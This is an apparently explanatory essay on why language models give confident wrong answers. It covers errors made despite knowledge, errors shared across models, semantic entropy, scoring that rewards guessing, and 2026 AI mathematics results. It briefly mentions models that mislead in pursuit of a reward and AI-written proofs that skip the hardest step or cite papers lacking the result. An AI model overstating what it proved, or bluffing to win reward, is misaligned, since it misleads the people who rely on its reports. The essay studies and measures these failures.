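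Finally, the researchers measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the first token, its lead over the second most likely token, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they set the cutoff where it best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 9% and 43% of the errors made despite knowledge counted as certain, across all three measures and both question sets, including results from models further trained to follow instructions.

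The percentages are shares of a small group of errors. Given everyday-sounding prompts, Mistral wrongly answered about 9% of the Natural Questions items it knew, and about 40% of those errors counted as certain by first-token probability. So it made confident errors on roughly 4% of the questions it knew.

The researchers used steering to check whether six out of six is a good test of knowledge. Steering adds a fixed adjustment to a model's internal numbers while it works, calculated here from the difference between the model's average internal state on right and wrong answers. Since steering supplies no new facts, it should help mainly when the model already knows the answer. On TriviaQA, it corrected 13% to 21% of the errors made despite knowledge and 5% to 7% of other errors. The gap supports the test, though most errors of both kinds remained.

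These results are almost no help in estimating how common imitative falsehoods are, and an earlier paper by some of the same researchers shows why. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) also examined errors that models make despite knowing the right answer, and found that 10% to 40% of them passed the certainty cutoff. It deliberately excluded cases in which the model takes a wrong answer to be true, as it does with a thoroughly learned myth.

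The paper shows that confident errors are not just random. Simhi and colleagues asked Llama the same questions using two prompts, one written in the voice of a child with a school project and the other as a story about two students taking a test. On TriviaQA, the confident errors under the two prompts overlapped by 27%, compared with less than 4% for randomly chosen errors. Instruction training also seemed to raise confidence in wrong answers. About a fifth of the original Mistral model's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about a fifth of the instruction-trained version's errors reached 0.9.

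All these models date from 2024. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) covers newer ones, but it measures knowledge, not certainty. The researchers tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To see whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage up to that fact and had it complete the sentence or answer a question. To see whether it could recall the fact, they asked four questions without the passage, two in each direction, such as which band first played at a certain club and where that band first played. The model had to answer each of the four correctly in at least five of eight tries.

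Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 models had stored 95% to 98% of the facts tested but could not reliably recall 25% to 33% of them when they had to answer immediately. Letting the models write out intermediate reasoning first recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly. A wrong answer from these models therefore seldom means that they lack the right one. The same could well be true of popular myths, because a model trained on a myth has usually been trained on corrections too. But the study used questions whose answers were hard to guess, which are quite unlike questions with a famous wrong answer.

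### Why agreement does not help

People often test a claim by looking for someone else who agrees with it. This works if the other person would have noticed a mistake, which is unlikely when both got the claim from the same source. Cracking your knuckles doesn't cause arthritis, but a reader who learned as a child that it does will find a model's warning familiar and have no more reason to check it than a true claim. The model may have learned the claim from text written by people like this reader.

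Asking the model again doesn't help either. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls an error self-consistent if the model's most probable answer is wrong and fifteen more answers, sampled at a temperature of 0.5, all have the same meaning as the first. Semantic entropy, which measures variation in meaning across answers, separated these errors from correct answers about as well as chance or worse.

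Tan and colleagues also compared nine models from the Qwen and Llama families, ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. The larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. If, for example, a small model makes 30 inconsistent and 10 self-consistent errors in a hundred questions, and a large one makes 10 of each, the large model is more accurate, but half of its errors recur when the question is asked repeatedly, compared with a quarter of the small model's.

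A self-consistent error need not be an imitative falsehood, because the first term describes how an error behaves and the second describes where it came from. Tan and colleagues suggest that popular misconceptions in the training text or biases from later training may cause self-consistent errors, but they did not test either explanation.

If asking the same model again fails, a user might try a different one. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards, which rank models by test score.

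| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even after the researchers accounted for company and, on HuggingFace, for underlying design and size. On Helm, a Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong.

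This overlap in errors does not prove that the models learned the same falsehoods. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so people would also choose the same wrong answers more often than chance. If the answer key is wrong, good models will agree on a correct answer that is marked wrong. Whatever its cause, the overlap makes one model less reliable as a check on another. When Kim, Garg and colleagues had a model grade other models using its own answers as the key, it overrated those less accurate than itself because it accepted the mistakes it shared with them.

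The overlap persists in newer models. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 305 legal questions with four options each and no internet access. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. That figure is inflated if it includes questions that only one model failed, where agreement is automatic.

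Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting does not help, because the vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions and the best single model on 90.5%. This is a little too harsh, since the vote beat 11 of the 15 models and a user may not know in advance which model is best. But the models averaged about 75%, and if 15 models of that accuracy made their mistakes independently, a majority would be right about 98% of the time. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often failed to select it.

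Manrique and colleagues call the common errors "shared misconceptions", but their analysis of the hardest questions suggests other causes. There were five questions that no model answered correctly. Two of these had "both" or "none" as the correct option, one depended on a document that the models had not received, one was ambiguous, and one concerned a point on which legal scholars disagree. Models could get all five wrong without having learned a false belief that Colombians hold and write down. The study is therefore better evidence that current models make the same errors than that they make them by imitating people.

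Models also share errors in forecasting, where there is no published answer to copy. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and finds that their errors have an average correlation of 0.77. The paper cites typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, though these come from earlier work. Some correlation is unavoidable, because an event that nobody expected makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. But the gap between models and humans is large enough that three similar forecasts from these models should be treated as little more evidence than one.

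Tan and colleagues conclude that self-consistent errors mostly belong to individual models, which at first seems to contradict all this. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. *HACK* likewise found little overlap between models in errors made despite knowledge, with scores of 0.09 to 0.16 on a scale where 1 means that the two sets of errors are identical.

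Most of the apparent conflict comes from what each study counts. The 60% on Helm applies only when both models are wrong, while the 9.6% is a share of all of one model's self-consistent errors, including those on questions that the other model answered correctly. If the second model correctly answers 70% of the questions that the first gets consistently wrong, and repeats the first model's answer on 60% of the rest, it shares only 18% of the errors, and fewer still if it must repeat them in every sample. The second model in Tan's comparison was also five times larger, so it probably answered many of the questions correctly. The questions in that study also required written answers, which allow a wider range of mistakes than a choice among three wrong options.

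A second model can therefore catch many of the first model's confident errors, as long as it doesn't share them. Tan and colleagues built a detector that reads the internal states of both models, and it recognized self-consistent errors better than a detector that used only the answering model. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) makes a similar case for reasoning problems, choosing the answer that most of a panel of independently trained models reach. In its analysis, the decisive condition is that the models' errors are uncorrelated.

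That condition is easier to meet in a long calculation than on a question with a famous wrong answer. Two models can make mistakes at different steps, and they are then unlikely to reach the same wrong number. On the mirror question, both were trained on text containing the same superstition, and a disagreement would suggest only that one had learned the correction better.

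## What is an uncertain guess, and how often is it right?

A chatbot can give a false answer that doesn't come from anything people wrote. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* describes a small test by Adam Kalai of OpenAI, one of its authors, and his colleagues. In May 2025, they asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. None of the chatbots searched the web.

| Source | Title | University and year |
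|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | *Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning* | Carnegie Mellon, 2002 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | *Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning* | Harvard, 2005 |
| Llama 4 Scout | *Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games* | MIT, 2007 |
| The real dissertation | *Probabilistic and On-line Methods in Machine Learning* | Carnegie Mellon, 2001 |

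The answers express no doubt, but assured wording is poor evidence of high confidence. The paper prints only one answer per chatbot, so a reader can't tell whether the same chatbot would have given the same title again. The disagreement among the three chatbots doesn't show that their confidence was low, since each could have been highly confident in a different wrong answer.

The researchers also asked another model, DeepSeek-V3, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three tries it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. Although it stated each date flatly, no two agreed, so these were uncertain guesses in confident wording. A user who asked only once would have seen no sign of this uncertainty. The 2026 paper *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* cites evidence that a model's internal states can carry information about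 whether an answer is correct even when the output is overconfident.

### Why clean training data still leads to errors

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives two explanations for such guesses, one for each stage of training. The first concerns pretraining and assumes that the training text contains no errors. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can learn one only by reading it. The share of birthday facts that appear exactly once in the text gives an estimate of how many the model never saw. Similarly, a birdwatcher who has seen many of the species on her list only once should expect to find more that are not on it yet.

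If 20% of the birthday facts appear exactly once, about 20% of new questions drawn from the same source should be about people whose birthdays the model has never read. A calibrated model spreads its probability over all 365 dates for each of them, so the date it gives is wrong 364 times in 365. A model that has only been pretrained should therefore give false answers to at least about 20% of the questions.

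The proof turns the model into a judge of whether statements are valid. It counts a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain cutoff, and then shows that the model's rate of false output is at least roughly twice its rate of misjudgements. A model that can't tell a true birthday from a false one will therefore also produce false ones. For arbitrary facts with *k* possible wrong answers and *N* training examples, the result (which holds with a probability of at least 99%) is

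error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*k* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

Here *s* is the share of facts seen once and *δ* measures miscalibration. If *s* is 20% and there are 364 possible wrong dates, a perfectly calibrated model trained on a billion examples must have an error rate of at least 19%. With a million examples, the guaranteed minimum drops to about 8%, because the formula gives a looser bound when there are fewer examples.

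The *δ* in the formula also allows a badly calibrated model to avoid these errors. A program that looks up answers in a fixed database and otherwise replies "I don't know" never invents a birthday, but it is badly calibrated in the sense that its output does not match the text it learned from. The paper therefore concludes that these errors are a natural result of learning to predict text, and that later training could remove them.

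Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the prediction on very simple models that choose each item in a list based only on the item before it. They trained the models on 10,000 film records and varied the share of records that appeared only once. As that share rose from 0% to 100%, the rate of false records in the output rose from about 0% to about 50%. The rate rose half as fast as the share because miscalibration also increased, which lowers the minimum in the formula. Repeating as little as 5% of the training examples cut false output by up to 40%, but it did so by deliberately making the models miscalibrated.

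This explanation fits birthdays better than dissertation titles. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) published a version of the OpenAI paper in *Nature* in May 2026, titled *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They point out that web pages and CVs usually mention a publication several times, so few publications should be facts seen only once, yet models have often invented references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network is a less reliable store of titles than a database. This version also opens with a different example, in which three chatbots each invented a meaning for the abbreviation PGGB. ChatGPT's was "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth"; one real meaning is Production Guild of Great Britain.

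### When does a guess pay?

The second explanation is that tests reward guessing. After pretraining, developers could train a model to admit ignorance, but most of the tests they use to compare models count "I don't know" as a failure. In one review of ten popular tests, nine gave no credit for it and one gave partial credit. When a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, guessing a birthday at random has an expected score of 1/365, which is higher than the 0 for "I don't know".

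The researchers propose a penalty for errors. For a chosen threshold *t*, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. An answer with a probability *p* of being right then has an expected score of

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 0.75 the penalty is 3 points. (The 2025 version prints 2, but its own formula gives 3, and the *Nature* version has the correct figure.)

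| Chance of being right | No penalty | Lose 1 (*t* = 0.5) | Lose 3 (*t* = 0.75) | Lose 9 (*t* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −0.80 | −2.60 | −8.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

A model that is 60% likely to be right should answer if the penalty for a mistake is 1 point, but not if it is 3 points. If there is no penalty, it should always answer.

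The *Nature* version adds experiments with SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Two OpenAI models show how the usual scoring can favour the less reliable one.

| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, no scoring rule stated | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, no scoring rule stated | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to make its best guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

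In the first comparison, o4-mini gets more questions right than GPT-5-mini but makes nearly four times as many errors. If each error subtracted 1 point, GPT-5-mini would score −4.8 per hundred questions and o4-mini −56.2. When the instructions asked for a best guess, GPT-5-mini was also more accurate than o4-mini, which got 20.2% right under the same instruction.

Kalai and colleagues therefore recommend "open rubrics", meaning questions that include the scoring rules for errors and for declining to answer. They tried this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. With one exception, the models declined more questions as the stated penalty for an error rose, but they still answered too many. When the penalty was 3 or 9 points, all four had negative scores, so a model that never answered would have done better.

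These results are good evidence about which behaviour the scoring rewards, but weaker evidence that scoring is the main reason models still guess, because the experiments did not vary the tests that developers use during training. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it declined most of the SimpleQA questions, so developers can evidently resist the pressure from scoring.

### Measuring doubt with semantic entropy

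A user who can't rely on the wording can turn to semantic entropy, which puts a number on how widely repeated answers differ in meaning. The method groups two answers together if each implies the other, as "Paris" and "It's Paris" do when the question is about the capital of France. It then adds up the probabilities of all the answers in each group and calculates

SE = −Σ *P*(*c*) ln *P*(*c*)

where *P*(*c*) is the probability of meaning *c* and the sum runs over all the meanings found. If the token probabilities are unavailable, a simpler version uses each meaning's share of the answers instead.

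Suppose a model answers ten times when asked what year a village hall opened. It gives 1921 four times, 1912 three times, 1931 twice and 1902 once. The semantic entropy is

−(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 1.28 nats

A nat is the unit of entropy when the formula uses natural logarithms. Ten identical answers have an entropy of 0, and ten different ones have an entropy of ln 10, or about 2.30. The example's entropy is 1.28 whichever year is correct. Four of the ten answers are right if the hall opened in 1921, and none are if it opened in 1950.

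*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) tested the method on six open models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families. The researchers used 400 test questions from each of five sets, which covered trivia, general knowledge, biology, Google searches and school arithmetic. They left out the background passages that came with some questions, because the models would otherwise have made too few mistakes to study. Each model answered each question once at temperature 0.1, which the researchers graded, and ten more times at temperature 1, which they used to calculate the entropy.

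The results below show how often each method scored a right answer as more certain than a wrong one, averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set. Scoring at random would give 0.5.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| The model's probability that its own answer is true | 0.698 |
| Entropy of the exact wording, ignoring meaning | 0.691 |
| A classifier trained on the model's internal states | 0.687 |

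Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to detect wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one try to the next. They exclude errors that a model repeats because it learned a common misconception, reasons systematically badly or misleads in pursuit of a reward. The test included some of these repeated errors, so the 0.790 probably understates how well the method detects the errors it was designed for.

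The self-consistent errors that Tan and colleagues studied fall into this gap, which newer methods such as *Semantic Energy* (2025) are meant to close. In *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues at the bank BNY looked at how often such errors occur by testing four models on seven sets of questions, including some about financial texts and handwritten cheques. On GPT-5.4, standard semantic entropy scored between 0.48 and 0.62, which is close to chance. All the sampled answers had the same meaning for 39% to 99% of the questions answered wrongly, depending on the question set.

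That doesn't prove that newer models repeat their errors so much more often. Pawar and colleagues grouped answers by how similar their numerical representations were and did not check whether each implied the other, so two summaries that differed in a single figure could easily land in the same group. On the financial summaries and the cheques, a version of entropy that used the same similarities without sorting answers into groups scored 0.75 and 0.77, compared with 0.49 and 0.50 for the standard method. So the answers did differ in useful ways that the grouping had hidden. The question sets were also small, with 30 to 200 examples each.

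Token probabilities can help when the repeated answers all have the same meaning. A score that combined these probabilities across the repeated answers reached 0.56 to 0.81 on GPT-5.4. But among the wrong answers whose repeats all had the same meaning, 21% to 56% had lower token uncertainty than the typical right answer, so neither agreement in meaning nor token uncertainty revealed these errors.

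### How often low-confidence answers are right

An answer can be true even when the model's confidence in it is low. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a model which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets, it sometimes gave KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which isn't. A user who got the first answer would have received a true but uncertain claim. Their method, which measures uncertainty as the entropy of meanings across repeated answers, can also report high uncertainty when there is hardly any. When asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, Llama 2 correctly answered 1 October 1998. The entropy was high only because some of the repeated answers gave just the year, and the method counted that as a different meaning.

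GPT-5-mini's SimpleQA results give a rough idea of how often such guesses are right. When told to guess, it answered 61.7 more questions per hundred and got 5.8 more right. If its other answers stayed the same, about 9% of the extra guesses were right, compared with 43% of the answers it gave when free to decline. Its guesses were therefore less likely to be right on the questions it had declined, but declining also withheld about 250 correct answers, along with some 2,400 errors.

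Kalai and colleagues also tested a filter that had each model answer a question twice and then judge whether its two answers were consistent. If they weren't, the filter replaced them with "I don't know". The percentages of right answers below come from the published scores, and the percentages of wrong answers follow from the scores with a one-point penalty.

| Model | Right, without → with filter | Wrong, without → with filter | Share of withheld answers that were right |
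|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | about 34% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | about 19% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | about 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | about 23% |

The last column is approximate because the published scores are rounded, and the figure for Claude is the least certain. But between about a fifth and a third of the answers that the models failed to repeat were correct. That is much higher than the 9% for GPT-5-mini, probably because the models could have declined to give most of these answers but didn't. The success rate of an uncertain guess depends on how many answers are plausible and how much the model can infer. It ranges from one in 365 for an unknown birthday to one in two for a yes-or-no question about which the model has no information.

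A model can also be uncertain about something widely known. Suppose its training text ends in March, and in July a user asks who won a football final played in June. Without web search, the model can only reason from earlier results, and it might give the favourite a 40% chance. If the favourite did win, the answer is true and fans already know it, and the model is unsure only because its training text ends before the match.

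### What a cautious filter throws away

The agreement filter removed roughly 820 wrong answers and about 430 right ones from Gemini 3 Pro's answers to the 4,326 questions. That is a good trade if errors do a lot of harm. But SimpleQA's questions cover only facts already on record, and nobody rated how surprising the answers were, so we can't tell from the experiment how many of the right answers it removed would have surprised people.

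There is a theoretical reason to expect such losses. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument about once-seen facts to true claims. It defines a discovery as a true claim that is absent from the training data. This is broader than "novel" as used here, because it would include the result of the June final. A model can make such a claim only by going beyond its training data, which is also how it makes up birthdays.

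Uzunoglu and colleagues divide unseen claims into a vast number of arbitrary ones, nearly all false, and a small "frontier" of claims that the training data makes plausible but does not settle. If on average a fraction *γ* of the frontier claims a model produces are true, it makes *γ*/(1 − *γ*) discoveries for every false frontier claim. That is one discovery per false claim at *γ* = 0.5, and one per nine false claims at *γ* = 0.1. Suppose that no frontier claim is more than 60% likely to be true, and that the model's confidence reflects this. A filter that keeps only claims with at least 90% confidence would then remove every false frontier claim and every discovery.

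They also trained models to propose chemical formulas with given properties and changes to DNA sequences with given effects. The correct answers postdated the models' original training. Models trained on data with more facts that appeared only once found more of these answers, but the relationship weakened when repeated training made the models less calibrated. Miao and Kearns reduced false output by deliberately miscalibrating models, so their method might also remove some true claims. *An Information–Theoretic Model of Abduction for Detecting Hallucinations in Explanations* raises a related objection that entropy-based detectors extrapolate from regularities already observed, which is a poor basis for judging an explanation that introduces a new cause.

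Whether the loss matters depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Under the scoring rule, if a wrong answer loses *L* times what a right one gains, a guess is worthwhile when its probability of being right is above *L*/(1 + *L*). Suppose a model gives a 5% chance that a feather pillow is causing someone's cough. Sleeping on a different pillow for a week is little trouble. If a wrong suggestion loses a fiftieth of what a right one gains, the threshold is about 2%, and the suggestion is worth making. Kalai and colleagues mention the weight limit of a lift as a case where errors are far more serious. If a wrong figure there loses a hundred times what a right one gains, the model should answer only if it is more than 99% likely to be right.

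## When is a confident and surprising claim really new?

Four mathematical results from 2026 are among the best documented candidates for AI claims that are both confident and really new. The accounts of these results don't include a measure of the model's confidence, but in each case the model, or the person working with it, presented the result as proved.

### Erdős Problem 728

The factorial of a whole number *n*, written *n*!, is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *n*. Erdős and three co-authors asked how large the gap *a* + *b* − *n* can be when *a*! × *b*! divides *n*! × (*a* + *b* − *n*)!. If *a* is 9, *b* is 6 and *n* is 12, the gap is 3, and 12! × 3! is 11 times 9! × 6!. Both *a* and *b* must be smaller than *n* by a fixed proportion, because very large values would make the question trivial.

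On 4 January 2026 Kevin Barreto, whose Christmas claim about Problem 333 had failed within hours, announced a proof. GPT-5.2 Pro had written the argument in prose, and Aristotle had translated it into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. But the question on Bloom's site was vague, and forum members decided that the proof was only a partial result. The next day Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether it could extend its argument to the version they had settled on. It replied that it could, and on 6 January Aristotle produced a formal proof that, for any two positive constants *C*₁ < *C*₂, infinitely many choices of *a*, *b* and *n* have a gap between *C*₁ log *n* and *C*₂ log *n*.

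Lean had checked the logic, and Tao vouched that the AI systems had worked without human mathematical help. A forum user searched for an earlier solution and found none. The method was less original. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, Nat Sothanaphan's translation of the formal proof into ordinary mathematics, describes the proof's strategy as similar to earlier work by Erdős and by the number theorist Carl Pomerance. When forum members asked Pomerance, he replied on 11 January that he should be able to get a similar result by modifying his own 2015 argument, with a lemma identical to one in the AI proof. He then did so and got a slightly stronger result.

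It helped Pomerance to know that a proof existed, but the theorem still can't have seemed very improbable to a specialist who could reach it by adapting an old paper. The case became a milestone because people regarded it as the first Erdős problem that AI had fully solved by itself, which is a reason to be surprised by the solver rather than by the claim. Problem 728 is therefore close to being a claim that is confident, true and novel but surprises nobody.

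### Erdős Problem 1196

In April 2026 Liam Price, a 23-year-old without an advanced degree in mathematics, gave GPT-5.4 an Erdős problem that had been open for more than sixty years and posted its answer on Bloom's site. Specialists had worked on the problem, but according to Tao, quoted in Futurism's *Mathematicians Claim Significant Discovery Using ChatGPT*, they had all started with the same standard sequence of moves and "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one". GPT-5.4 instead used a well-known formula that nobody had thought of applying to this type of question.

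Human experts had to work out what the proof meant before they could judge it. Jared Lichtman, a Stanford mathematician who wrote his doctoral thesis on a related subject, called the raw output "quite poor" and said an expert had to sift through it. Price, Lichtman, Tao and five others then wrote a paper, *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains*, which *Autonomous AI Agents Systematically Diverge From Human Preferences in Proof Formalization* (2026) cites. A primitive set is a set of whole numbers in which none divides another, such as 6, 10 and 15.

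The surprising part was the method, which applied an old formula to this problem for the first time. Tao said that this had given mathematicians a new way to think about large numbers, but he left its long-term significance open.

### The unit-distance conjecture

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Nine points in a three-by-three grid with unit spacing have 12 such pairs. With many points, a finer grid gives more. If the spacing is a fifth of a unit, two points are one unit apart when they are five steps apart along a row or column, or three steps apart in one direction and four in the other. A point far from the edge then has 12 partners instead of 4. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do substantially better than a grid, however many points there were.

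On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its internal general-purpose models had disproved this. The accompanying paper prints the model's prompt and an account of its reasoning. The model used tools from algebraic number theory to show that for infinitely many values of *n* some arrangements have many more unit distances than the square grid. Within days the mathematician Will Sawin used the same reasoning to improve the result. According to ScienceAlert's *Stunning AI Solution For 80-Year-Old Problem Shocks Mathematicians*, Sawin's arrangements reportedly start to beat the grid only at around 10^2,000,000 points. No drawing or computer experiment could have come near that number, which may help explain why people had expected otherwise.

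Human surprise is unusually easy to establish in this case because the conjecture was a published record of what people expected. Bloom had ranked the problem among his ten favourites from Erdős and thought a solution was far off. In *AI solved an 80-year maths problem. Here’s why this matters beyond mathematics*, he told The Indian Express, "Like most people, I was expecting a proof."

Bloom was one of nine mathematicians who verified the argument. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal winner, wrote that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, if a person had submitted it. OpenAI published his remarks in an article and could choose whom to invite. Sawin's extension of the argument is better evidence that it works. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) attributes the high opinion of the result to its new method.

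Judgements about whether a claim is new can change. *FrontierMath Erdős*, which Bloom co-wrote, warns that a small change to existing methods can solve even a famously difficult problem, and that experts may need time to tell a significant new idea from repackaged work.

### The Jacobian conjecture

The Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller set out in 1939, is about polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another of the same length using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. For instance, the map that turns (*x*, *y*) into (*x* + *y*², *y*) has an inverse, which turns (*x*, *y*) into (*x* − *y*², *y*). The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches space around each point. The conjecture is that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map always has a polynomial inverse.

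On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a Harvard mathematician employed by Anthropic, posted a counterexample in three dimensions and said he had found it with the company's Claude Fable 5 model. The counterexample also disproves the conjecture in every higher dimension, because one can add coordinates and leave them unchanged. The two-dimensional case is unaffected.

Checking such a counterexample takes calculation and very little judgement. The checker confirms that the determinant is constant and finds two inputs that give the same output, which rules out an inverse. Anyone with algebra software can do this, so this result depended much less on expert readers than the previous two did.

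The conjecture had gone unproved for almost 90 years, and in 1998 the mathematician Stephen Smale put it on his list of 18 problems for the next century. Yet Andrew Blumberg, whose comments appear in The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery*, said that finding a counterexample was exactly what he would expect AI to be able to do. There are too many polynomials for people to search by hand, but machines can search them. A person can find that ability unremarkable and still be surprised that the conjecture is false. Blumberg accepted the counterexample as new but thought it taught mathematicians almost nothing.

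### The failures that nobody announces

These four cases, like the entries in the community register, became known because they succeeded, so they can't be used to estimate a success rate. *FrontierMath Erdős* cites a 2026 lecture in which Tao made the same complaint about the evidence for AI in mathematics generally.

The benchmark's results include the failures. Five AI models each tried 68 open Erdős problems that Bloom had chosen for their difficulty and interest, with a budget of $300 per problem. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and the others solved none. But a model that reaches its budget limit without an answer hasn't made a false claim, so studying confident new falsehoods requires proofs that AI systems presented as finished.

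First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, has collected such proofs. Contributors submit problems from their own research, which they have solved without publishing the solutions. In February 2026, the organizers posted a first batch of ten problems and let anyone try them for a week, but did not grade the answers. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) mentions one attempt by OpenAI that at first seemed likely to be correct, but was reassessed after experts and others in the community criticized it.

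*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the second batch, a controlled test of ten problems. Each had a known proof of at most eight pages that needed a nonstandard idea. The organizers first gave candidate problems to several leading models for up to 30 minutes each. They dropped one problem because it followed immediately from a published result, and another because a model found a paper from which the answer followed quickly. The models solved none of the ten problems that remained.

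The organizers then ran four systems themselves: OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three academic programs that call public models many times and combine or check the results. Each had 24 hours for all ten problems, with no human help. A technical fault left one system with nine answers, so there were 39 submissions in total. Thirty specialists refereed them, two or three to each submission, and saw random animal names in place of the systems' names. The project has accepted donations from OpenAI and Anthropic, but this blinding makes it hard for a referee to favour a donor.

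| Rating | Meaning | Pass |
|---|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | Only stylistic objections | Yes |
| Minor revisions | A few errors that are easy to correct | Yes |
| Major revisions | A flaw that needs significant work | No |
| Reject | No clear way to rescue the strategy | No |

Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing answer. That figure credits the best of four attempts, so it is a poor guide to whether any single proof is correct. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) reuses the referee reports after dropping one system whose proofs each had many errors. Of the remaining proofs, it keeps the 3 that every referee rated essentially flawless and the 13 for which every referee demanded major revisions. The three better systems therefore submitted at least 13 proofs that none of their referees would pass. These counts don't give an error rate, because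 they leave out proofs with minor errors and proofs on which the referees disagreed.

In such a case, the statement may well be true, but the claim that the submitted argument proves it is false. Referees repeatedly found that submissions covered the routine parts in meticulous detail but skipped the hardest step, so careful detail in most of a proof was no sign that the difficult part was sound. Some submissions relied on "standard arguments" for a key claim, or cited papers that didn't contain the result.

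All four systems claimed to have solved Problem 2, in discrete geometry, and three of them had. Before the referees started reading, that claim was equally surprising whichever system made it. Nobody recorded confidence scores, and handing in an answer is weak evidence of confidence because the rules asked for ten answers. The referees had four typeset papers under animal names, and could not have used confidence or surprise to decide which one to reject.

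The three correct answers to Problem 2 weren't very new. They translated a proof that the problem's author had published for a similar question, and several copied his phrasing and even his labels without citing him. One system solved Problem 5, on equations with random noise, with an approach that differed from the human solution and impressed the referees. Both problems yielded correct proofs of unpublished results, and only people who knew the literature could see how much the proofs differed in novelty.

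First Proof released a third batch on 14 October 2026, with five systems and solutions of up to twelve pages. Jiang and colleagues note that its scoring also accounts for the work of reading an incorrect proof. They advise against pooling its success rate with the second batch's, because both the problems and the scoring changed.

### Where the largest claims stand in December 2026

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for settling whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth or can break down in finite time. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution. Its 166-page proof addresses one formulation of the problem, in which an outside force may act on the fluid (*AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, 2026).

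OpenAI also wrote out its result in Lean, which is strong evidence that the logic is correct. It is harder to tell whether the ideas are original. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) reported the next day that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had posted related results with Alpöge only hours before OpenAI's announcement. Their work built on a programme started by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Buckmaster also described his dealings with OpenAI. The blogger was still trying to understand what had happened.

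In November Alpöge posted a heavily AI-assisted proof that a flow can break down even without an outside force, along with about 600,000 lines of Lean. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* lists both results. OpenAI's theorem is therefore probably true, and its place in the grid depends mainly on how much of the argument others had already worked out.

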